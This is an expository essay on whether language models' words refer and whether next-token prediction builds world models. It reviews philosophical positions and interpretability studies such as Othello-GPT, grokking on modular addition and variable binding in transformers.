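Paul Grice's analysis of these intentions is demanding. Someone who shouts "Fire!" intends her audience to believe that there is a fire, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. If a nervous tic had made her shout the word, she would have meant nothing by it, even if everyone ran. Leighton objects that much ordinary language does not fit this analysis. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates without intentions this complex. The second premise is also open to dispute. Millière and Buckner cite an argument by Attah that language models can have communicative intentions if we define such intentions by their function and require less than Grice did.

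Even if both premises are true, the argument proves only that models are not speakers in a demanding sense. Their sentences could still be about things. Leighton warns against sliding from "communicative intention" to "intentionality", the philosophers' word for aboutness. The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye went further in 2025 and argued that the outputs of language models are literally meaningless. Leighton replies that maps and inscriptions have no minds either, yet people can rely on them and check whether they are correct. That is true, but somebody made the map to show a place, so a defender of language models still has to explain how the models' words became connected to things.

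### Reference through a chain of use

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, writing about people, argued that a name gets its reference from its history. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman, other people pick up the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the end of this chain refers to Feynman even if all she can say about him is that he was a physicist, which is true of thousands of people. Speakers can also refer to someone they are wrong about, so a person who thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein.

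Philosophers call such views externalist, because they place part of what determines meaning outside the speaker's head. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in 2024. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, people can refer to things despite ignorance and error, so a model may be able to refer without direct experience. The people who wrote its training text belonged to the right chains, and the model's words can inherit reference from theirs if the model counts as part of the linguistic community. This is a direct answer to the dictionary argument, because the learner does not have to work out what connects the words to things when other people's use of the words already connects them.

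The answer assumes that a model uses the same words as the community. Critics object that models process tokens, which need not have a history of use. For example, nobody has ever used the fragment "appiness" from "unhappiness" to name anything. This problem seems minor, because the tokens form whole words by the time anyone reads them, as letters do in print.

A greater difficulty is Kripke's own condition that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she learned it from. If she hears about Napoleon and gives that name to her pet aardvark, she has started a new chain. It is unclear whether a language model can intend anything, but Millière and Buckner describe several ways around the condition.

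Steffen Koch argues that a model can do without the intention Kripke requires, because the intention was meant to keep later uses in line with earlier ones, and engineers already build language models to reproduce the patterns in people's usage. Koch makes this claim for proper names and for natural kind terms, such as "gold" or "water". Jessica Pepp rejects the condition altogether. People sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and children use names competently at an early age, so she concludes that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. Emma Borg also holds that the historical links are enough. On her account, a model's words mean what they mean in the public language, because the community settles their meaning. She denies that this gives the model "original intentionality", the capacity to think about things without borrowing the connection from anyone else, which she regards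 as necessary for agency and conscious understanding.

When a theory requires little for reference, showing that a model refers doesn't tell us much about the model. If mechanical repetition is enough, a real parrot that has picked up the word "Feynman" would seem to refer to Feynman too. Koch's version excludes the parrot, because parrots were not bred to preserve the use of names. But training keeps a model's usage in line with its text only on the whole. If many writers confuse two people who share a name, a model that matches the text will confuse them too. A person who intends to keep the two apart has a reason to correct herself when she discovers the mistake, and Koch's account needs something in the model or its training to fill the role of that intention.

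### Borrowed meaning

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald proposed in 2024 that a language model is a cultural technology, more like a library than a librarian. A book understands nothing, but its sentences, and those in a photocopy of it, have meaning because a person wrote them. The comparison is harder to apply to language models because they produce sentences that appear in no book. In a passage that Søgaard quotes, Lederman and Mahowald answer that the model copies individual words from human text and assembles them in ways that depend causally on what made that text intelligible. On their view, a new sentence about Feynman can therefore have meaning even if no person has ever used it to mean something.

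They also raised a problem for their own view. A model can, for example, draw a monster out of keyboard characters and name its left horn "Bixby". No chain of use connects the name to that horn, because the horn did not exist until the model drew it. Yet if the model adds that Bixby is longer than the other horn, the sentence seems to be true or false of that horn. Introducing a name appears to require an intention to name a particular thing, which a library cannot have.

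Lederman and Mahowald respond with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. On this view, a model could intend "Bixby" to stand for the horn. This removes the problem but gives up much of the comparison between models and libraries, since we can explain what a library does without attributing beliefs to it. Pepp suggests instead that naming requires only a more primitive capacity to have an object in mind, which a model might achieve by processing the picture it is producing.

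Another philosopher, Mallory, accepts that the outputs are literally meaningless and says readers engage in a useful make-believe. One could also say that the user completes the naming when she adopts the word, but then the model's remark about Bixby was neither true nor false until somebody read it.

### Grounding through post-training

These replies are about the words a model produces. Whether anything inside the model represents the world is a separate question. As the discussion of grammatical number showed, a representation has to carry information that the system uses and be capable of being wrong. Training text can plausibly supply information about the world, since people's dealings with it shaped what they wrote, but it is harder to explain how something inside the model could be wrong about the world.

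Millière and Buckner illustrate the difficulty with a frog. Flies cause a state in the frog's brain, but occasionally a bee causes it too. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers reply that the state represents flies because natural selection preserved it for detecting flies, so when a bee causes it, it misrepresents the bee as a fly. Pretraining selects a language model's internal states for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, which is why Patrick Butlin and others have doubted that it can make those states represent things in the world.

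Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that post-training can supply this function. During pretraining, for example, a state that makes the model favour "Sydney" as the capital of Australia reduces the loss wherever a writer has made that mistake. During post-training, a human judge who checks the facts prefers "Canberra", however often people write "Sydney", and training strengthens whatever in the model led to that answer. States survive this process partly because they contributed to answers that were right about Australia. If one of them later contributes to a wrong answer, it has failed at what training selected it for, as the frog's state fails when a bee triggers it.

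If this is right, images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A text-only model could represent the world if its post-training rewarded accuracy. A model that learned only to predict people's captions for pictures might not, because it would do best by reproducing the captioners' mistakes. Mollo and Millière therefore disagree with both Harnad's remedy and the sceptics.

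Human judges, however, reward what they believe to be true. The selected states might therefore have the function of tracking what judges accept rather than how things are, which is the same problem as the frog's. The two rarely differ when judges check carefully, and a program that tests answers leaves less room for them to differ. The argument is therefore strongest for subjects on which somebody checked the answers, but a model can discuss many others.

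Søgaard objects to any view on which only chatbots' words refer. Søgaard imagines a base model that already performs so well that post-training changes none of its weights. The models before and after post-training would then be identical, but on such a view only the second model's words would refer. People could copy both and share the copies online until nobody knew which were which. Søgaard finds this absurd. But history makes this kind of difference to banknotes, since a perfect forgery is physically identical to a genuine note but is not money. Theories of meaning differ on whether reference also depends on history or only on a system's current state.

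### What evidence could settle

Søgaard identifies five positions in the literature and adds a sixth. The second column of the table is about the kind of meaning that conceptual role semantics describes.

| Position | Do models grasp relations between words? | Do their words refer to things? | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
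| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches that of the world | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch; Lederman and Mahowald |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Butlin; Mollo and Millière |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and outside causes | Søgaard |

Søgaard suspects that the disagreement between the top two rows is mostly about terminology. Both camps agree that models recognise synonyms and infer one sentence from another, but they disagree about whether to call this syntax or meaning.

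Evidence is more useful for deciding whether a model's internal structure matches something outside it. Suppose researchers train one set of word vectors on English text and another on German text, with no translations in either. If the two sets of points have similar shapes, a program can rotate one to fit the other and then pair nearby words to make a bilingual dictionary. Researchers have done this starting with a few dozen known word pairs, and later with none. They have also aligned text models with vision models, using very little guidance. Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if the models had learned only syntax or relations between words.

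The English–German result is limited evidence of reference, because it connects words only to other words, as Harnad's dictionary does. The match with vision models is stronger evidence, because it connects words to another system's representations of things. Søgaard still calls this "weak" reference, because it doesn't connect words to the things themselves.

An old objection, from the mathematician Max Newman, is that structural similarity is trivial, because anyone free to choose the relations can find the same structure in almost any large enough collection of objects. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance, so the relations cannot be chosen freely. He adds that models whose structure fits other languages or databases of facts more closely also tend to perform better, which suggests that the match contributes to their success. Experiments can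 test whether it does, but they cannot determine whether such a match amounts to reference.

Experiments could not decide either whether a model's words refer through chains of use or through human feedback, since defenders of the two views can agree on every fact about the model and its history. Leighton says the same of the whole debate. Followers of Grice hold that meaning requires intentions, while other theories require reliable causal links, functions or a role in social practice, so the verdict on the same machine depends on the theory. Leighton goes slightly too far, though, in counting the claim that models have no mental states among the agreed facts, since an interpretationist would dispute it.

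Søgaard argues for combining internal and external causes partly because training starts from random weights, which affect the finished model but are not determined by the text or the people involved. This shows that history outside the model does not explain everything about it, but externalists need only claim that it explains what the words refer to. His better reason is that different words may need different treatment. Resemblances between colours can help to fix what "orange" refers to. When writers have said much the same things about two obscure people, resemblances cannot settle which name refers to whom, but a chain of use can.

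### What a model would gain by referring

Søgaard objects that externalism makes understanding too easy. A model might learn nothing from its training text except that a capital letter often follows a full stop, yet it would have the same causal connection to that text as a model that learned a great deal. Similarly, two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one relying on the connection between slamming and doors and the other on an accidental connection between Benny and doors. The training text cannot explain why the first seems to understand the sentence better.

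This is a good objection to the claim that a chain of use provides understanding, but not to the claim that it provides reference, because externalism began with the observation that people refer to things they know almost nothing about. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

A model can be right or wrong about particular things only if its words refer to them. If they do, a model that gives Feynman's year of birth as 1920 has produced a falsehood about Feynman, who was born in 1918. If they do not, it has produced a string that readers mistake for a falsehood about him. Reference would not enable the model to recognise an elm or explain how faulty wiring starts a fire, nor would it make the model's next sentence about Feynman more likely to be true. Those abilities depend on what the model has learned and how it uses it. Even if a model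 kept an accurate record of everything that happens in a story and used it well, a sceptic about reference could still deny that the record was about anything.

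## Whether predicting text builds a model of the situation it describes

Suppose a story reads: "Ann made a pot of coffee and filled two cups. Ben poured the rest down the sink. When Ann picked up the pot again, it was". The next word is probably "empty". A network could get this right because it has seen many similar sentences, or because it keeps a record of what is in the pot and updates it as the story goes on. Countless different stories leave a pot empty, and a network that keeps such a record doesn't have to learn each of them separately. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, training teaches a network whatever distinctions help it to predict the next token. There is much less pressure to track facts that rarely affect the text, so a record learned this way may be incomplete.

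Researchers say that a network has a world model if its internal record of the situation preserves the structure of the domain and the network uses that record to produce its output.

### Probes and interventions

A record of the pot, like the record of grammatical number, must carry the information, and the network must use it. Researchers check the first condition with a probe. They run the network on many texts, save its activations at one layer and label each set with the fact of interest, such as whether the pot is empty. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations, and test it on activations not used in training. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum.

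A successful probe can be misleading. A powerful probe may compute the fact from traces of the input rather than find it already represented in the network, so researchers also run the probe on an untrained network for comparison. The information may also have no effect on the network's output. Beckmann and Queloz note that a network that compresses its data efficiently will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the data, so a correlation is not enough to show that the network models the situation.

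Researchers therefore add a causal intervention. They change the activations until the probe's output switches from "empty" to "full", let the network finish its computation, and check whether the network's output fits a full pot. If it still fits an empty one, the network was not using the information the probe detected.

### Othello-GPT

These tests are easiest to run where the true situation is always known, as in a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs change colour. A single move can change many squares, and a list of moves doesn't include these changes.

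In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player put a disc, such as E3. The training data did not include the discs' colours, the captures or the layout of the board. After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time in games it had never seen.

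The researchers then used probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify each disc's colour. When the labels were instead "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. These labels work because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, and the two colours are otherwise interchangeable. A disc is black if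 it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe cannot combine ownership and turn in this way.

For the intervention, Li and his co-authors changed the activations so that the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, which is especially good evidence because the network cannot have learned from any game what to predict there. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations. They could also remove a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

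Othello-GPT therefore passes both tests. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, which makes it less likely that the earlier probes had learned the board from their labels.

### A board computed from many local rules

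A person following a game of Othello applies the same rule for capturing discs across the whole board after each move. Othello-GPT cannot work through a game move by move, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Researchers who analysed its computations in 2024 described them as a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might be that if the opponent has just played A4 and already holds C4, and B4 was the player's, then B4 is now the opponent's. This is correct, but it applies only to those three squares.

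*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* supports part of this description. The 2025 study used decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions) to describe when individual neurons activate. Many neurons followed short rules that matched the mechanics of the game, and intervening on these neurons changed the network's predictions as expected. Other computations were spread over many neurons and did not fit such rules.

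The network also doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read every square correctly. Late in the game, most of the empty squares are often legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But changing a disc in the network's internal board in late positions still changed its predictions correctly, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network therefore seems to use both the board and shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes such cases as evidence for a world model that explains only part of a system's behaviour.

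A patchwork of heuristics can produce an accurate board, so finding them does not show that the board representation is an illusion. But it does raise doubts about whether the board would still be accurate in situations the heuristics don't cover.

### Three demands on a world model

People who disagree about whether a network has a world model often expect different things of one. Some expect it to be locally accurate, giving a correct next step in nearly every situation. Others expect it to be globally coherent, so that it treats two histories that lead to the same situation alike and tells different situations apart even if the difference only matters many steps later. Others expect it to be usable for planning, so that the network can reach a goal after something unexpected happens or apply what it has learned to a new task.

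Accuracy in predicting individual next steps is, by itself, weak evidence that a system models the situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes legal moves in over 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

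They therefore devised two tests of coherence. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same situation and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different situations and checks whether the network allows different continuations where it should. Othello-GPT scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on both.

A second version, which Li and his colleagues had trained on championship games, scored 0 on compression, although about 95% of its top predictions were legal. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games. Expert players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so their games reveal less about the rules. But there were also far fewer championship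 games, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### Finding routes without a coherent map

The same researchers tested whether a transformer can learn a city's streets from directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes through its 4,580 intersections. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets.

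Both models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection with 91% accuracy in the shortest-route model and 99% in the random-walk model. Between places that had not been paired in training, 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible.

The compression test, however, compared pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The shortest-route model allowed the same continuations after both routes in only 10% of cases. The random-walk model did so in 50%, although it distinguished different situations almost perfectly.

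This test is strict, because a single continuation that the model allows after one route but not the other counts as a failure. The random-walk model scored 100% when the researchers considered only the next turn, so a low score might reflect a few scattered errors in an otherwise good map. To check, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that each model's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random slips in following a correct map.

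These errors mattered when the researchers forced the models to take detours. Replacing 1% of turns with other possible turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to about two-thirds. The random-walk model's routes stayed valid much more often. The shortest-route model was trained only on shortest routes, which never show how to recover from a wrong turn, so learning to recover would have done little to improve its performance in training. It could still plan a route under familiar conditions, so some success at planning doesn't require a coherent map.

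### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

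The researchers then trained the model to predict the force on each planet. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When the researchers based the predictions on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

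*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the model received its data. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, a network has no information that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. The trained model had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have computed the force of gravity.

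Liu and his co-authors trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. When a model was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it was given only the last two positions, the R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's approach because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. The model given 100 positions made better predictions, so training for accurate prediction would not push it towards Newton's approach.

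The force result is less impressive than it sounds, because any model that accurately predicts a planet's next position from the last two has almost computed the force already. The next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one, is roughly proportional to the planet's acceleration and so to the force on it. The researchers also used probes without intervening on the models, so they did not show that either model used what the probes found. But their study does show that the failure in 2025 depended on the training set-up and was not a general limit of transformers.

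Vafa's 2025 study found a similar problem with Othello. It gave networks 100 examples of boards, each arbitrarily labeled 0 or 1, and measured how often they then gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to rely on the board when learning a new task. Instead, the trained networks tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves. This is consistent with the earlier interventions, because a network can use a representation for the task it was trained on without using it to learn another.

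| Network | Locally accurate? | Globally coherent? | Usable for planning or new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Yes | Yes, in predicting moves | Copes with unexpected moves, but similar training did not help with new labels |
| Othello, championship games | Mostly | No | Fails after unexpected moves |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | Yes | No | Finds new routes, but often fails after detours |
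| Manhattan, random walks | Yes | Partly | Copes much better with detours |
| Orbits, 2025 study | Yes | No | Predicts the wrong forces |

### Models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary writing describes the world incompletely, and researchers rarely have a full record of the situation a text is about, so the evidence about models trained on such writing is less complete.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent space and time. For space, as Liu and colleagues describe it, projecting a model's internal vectors onto a suitable plane can reveal a map of the world. This shows that the vectors carry information about where places are, but it does not by itself show that the model uses the map to answer questions about distance or could use it to plan a journey. Such a map also stays the same from one text to the next, unlike the coffee pot in the story, which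 goes from full to empty within a few sentences.

In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave two language models further training on artificial texts about changing situations and probed the models' activations. According to Kenneth Li and colleagues, who ran the Othello study, the activations encoded the state of the described world at least weakly. This supports the idea that models can keep track of a situation, but the result falls well short of the almost perfect board found in Othello-GPT.

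Evidence that a model uses its representations is stronger for individual things than for whole situations. Changing the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet changed what the model wrote. Beckmann and Queloz add that the feature was most strongly active only when the text or image involved that bridge, so it was not a general feature for bridges or famous landmarks. Neither finding shows that the model keeps track of the bridge's situation, such as whether it is open or closed.

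In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested coherence more directly, using puzzles about three people in three seats. They gave eight language models clues that settled who sat where, and GPT-4 solved every puzzle. They then gave each model two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. For example, "Ann is in seat 1" leaves the same possibilities as "Ben and Carl sit next to each other, and Ann is not in seat 3". The model had to judge whether further statements were compatible with each set. GPT-4 gave consistent answers for only 21% of the situations tested, and the best of the eight models for 53%.

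These scores understate the models' consistency, because one mismatch among five statements was enough to fail. If mismatches were independent, a model consistent on 90% of statements would pass only 59% of the time. GPT-4's 21% corresponds to consistency on about 73% of statements, whereas random yes-or-no answers would match on 50% and pass about 3% of the time. GPT-4 therefore had some grasp of which seatings remained possible, but its conclusions still depended on how the clues described them. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common, so the scores do not show how current systems would do.

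## How a trained network carries out a rule, and when it uses heuristics instead

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based an objection to neural networks on this property of language, which they called systematicity. The ability to understand one sentence comes with the ability to understand others built from the same parts. Language is also productive, which means that people can understand any number of sentences they have never seen or heard before. The standard explanation of both properties is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are combined.

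A classical computer program is compositional by design. It stores "Jerry", "loves" and "Paul" as separate symbols, and its rule for "X loves Y" applies to whatever symbols fill the two places. A neural network instead has patterns of activity across many units, and training adjusts its weights to fit examples. This design doesn't guarantee that what the network learns about Jerry loving Paul will carry over to Paul loving Jerry. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that neural networks either fail to explain systematicity and productivity or succeed only by implementing a classical system of symbols. In the second case, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the symbols explain the success and the network is merely the hardware.

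### Tests of composition

As in the experiments on subject-verb agreement, researchers test this by training networks on artificial datasets. These datasets deliberately leave out certain combinations. Some tests use a known word in a familiar structure, but in a position where it hasn't appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject during training and then as an object in the test. Other tests require a new structure. The training sentences might go no deeper than "the cup on the table in the kitchen", while the test sentences add "of the house by the lake".

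Standard transformers are almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but in a 2022 study they failed almost completely on new structures. Later researchers, whom Millière and Buckner cite, found that the datasets partly caused this failure. For instance, a structure might always occur at the same position in the training sentences, so that a network could learn the position instead of the structure. When the researchers removed such coincidences without changing what any sentence meant, standard transformers did much better on new structures. The original failures therefore do not show that a transformer cannot learn a structural rule, and they are weaker evidence for Fodor and Pylyshyn than they first appear.

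Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni changed the training instead. In 2023 they trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages rather than on one large dataset. In one such language, "dax" might stand for a red dot, "lug" for a blue dot and "dax fep" for three red dots. From a few such examples, the network has to work out what "lug fep" stands for. The next language has different rules, so the network has to get better at inferring new rules rather than remember what "fep" meant. On instructions it had not seen, the network was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes.

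Critics replied that this success was brittle. The network failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned and could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. Its accuracy also depended on arbitrary details, such as which word stood for which meaning.

The problem with repetitions is less serious, because people also lose count, and a limit on length may affect performance without showing that the underlying competence is missing. The dependence on labels is harder to excuse, because a rule for "three times" should work the same way whether "dax" means red or blue. According to Millière and Buckner, the dispute depends on whether the goal is to match an ideal symbolic system or to match people, who are not perfectly systematic themselves. Even if everyone agreed on the goal, test scores could not show how the network gets its answers.

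### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost everything that a very small network does. They trained a one-layer transformer on sums that wrap around at 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training and tested the network on the rest.

A clock wraps around at 12. Seven hours after 9 o'clock it is 4 o'clock, so 9 + 7 = 4 modulo 12. You can find this by turning the hour hand. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 7 is a turn of 210. Together they make 480 degrees, or one full turn plus 120 degrees, so the hand points to 4.

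The network adds in much the same way. For a sum a + b modulo n, it carries out three steps:

1. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/n and k is a whole number. On the clock, k is 1 and w is 30 degrees.
2. It combines the two angles using the rules of trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
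3. It gives every possible answer c a score:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For 9 + 7 on the clock, 9 is at 270 degrees, whose cosine and sine are 0 and −1, and 7 is at 210 degrees, whose cosine and sine are about −0.87 and −0.5. Step 2 turns these into about −0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 120 degrees. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes step 3 as undoing the rotation by c and checking whether the result matches. The score is a cosine, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so it peaks where a + b − c is a multiple of n. The answer 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score about 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

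With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, when the right answer scores 1. The network widens this gap by using five values of k at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), like five clocks whose hands move at different speeds. The right answer scores 1 on all five, but a wrong answer's score varies from clock to clock. If the five scores were added with equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and its neighbours about −2 each.

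The researchers based this account on periodic patterns in the network's activations, then tested it by changing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values calculated from formulas, and its accuracy did not change. The trigonometry therefore describes how the network computes its answers, not just a pattern in its activations.

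This procedure meets the definition of rule-governed computation because it treats 9 + 7 and 58 + 91 the same way and works for sums that were not in the training set. The rule is still narrow, since the network has an angle for each of 113 numbers and would have to learn new angles to add modulo 114.

### From memorising to calculating

The network did not use this procedure at first. It soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on other sums. Its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it was discovered when someone left a training run going while on vacation.

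Nanda and colleagues found that the change was much more gradual inside the network. At intervals during training, they removed the five frequencies from the output and tested the network on its training examples. This should spoil answers calculated by rotation but leave memorised ones intact. For the first 1,400 passes, the network relied on memory. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its score on new sums hardly moved. Between 9,400 and 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its score on new sums rose sharply. For thousands of passes, then, the network was developing a general method that tests of its behaviour would not have revealed.

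The network could have got its training examples right by memorising them. Weight decay pushed it towards a general method. This common training setting steadily shrinks all the weights, so that only those that reduce the loss enough stay large. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights in total than storing one procedure that produces them all. When the researchers trained networks without weight decay or anything similar, the networks only memorised their examples. With enough training examples, the delay disappeared, and performance on old and new sums improved together.

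Two networks can follow the same rule for adding numbers but carry it out differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different circuits for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that in two-layer networks, the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network uses.

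### Following variables through a program

Addition modulo 113 involves a fixed set of numbers, but to handle Fodor and Pylyshyn's "X loves Y", a network must keep track of whatever currently fills each place. Computer scientists call this variable binding. A conventional computer does it by storing each value at an address in memory. Classicists such as Gary Marcus have argued that neural networks have trouble with variable binding.

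Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 12 layers on short programs such as this one:

b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:

The last line is a query for the value of z, which is 8. The real programs had 17 lines. Finding the answer took up to four steps, and other lines led to irrelevant values.

In the first 800 training steps, the network learned only to answer with a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it learned to copy the number from the first line of the program, or sometimes from the second. This shortcut worked because long chains of variables tended to start near the top. Much later in training, its accuracy rose again and eventually passed 99.9%, regardless of where the answer was or how many steps it took to reach.

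To see how the trained network did this, the researchers ran it on pairs of programs that differed in one number, such as "b = 8" and "b = 3". They copied activations from the second run into the first, one location at a time. If the network answered 3 instead of 8, that location carried the value. In the later layers, the value moved along the chain, from the 8 to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the end of the program. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused a procedure rather than learning each step separately.

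The network also represented a variable's name and its numerical value in separate small sets of directions in its activations. Swapping the activations between two programs along only one set changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for the number directions and 87% for the name directions.

Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of computation that is not content-specific, because the path the information takes depends on the program's structure and not on which letters and digits it contains. (Millière worked on both papers.) Copying the number from the first line, by contrast, ignores how the program sets z. But the evidence that the procedure is general has gaps. Wu and colleagues suggest that it can trace chains of any depth, although no test program needed more than four steps. Since the network uses roughly one layer for each step and has only 12 layers, it must fail on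 chains beyond some length. In the four-step programs, the interventions also traced the value only as far as the second assignment, even though the network still answered correctly.

The network kept using the shortcut after it had learned the general rule. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers of the fully trained network still mostly sent the number straight to the end of the program. The network switched to the general procedure only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. This differs from the usual account of grokking, in which a network discards its early shortcuts once it has learned a better method.

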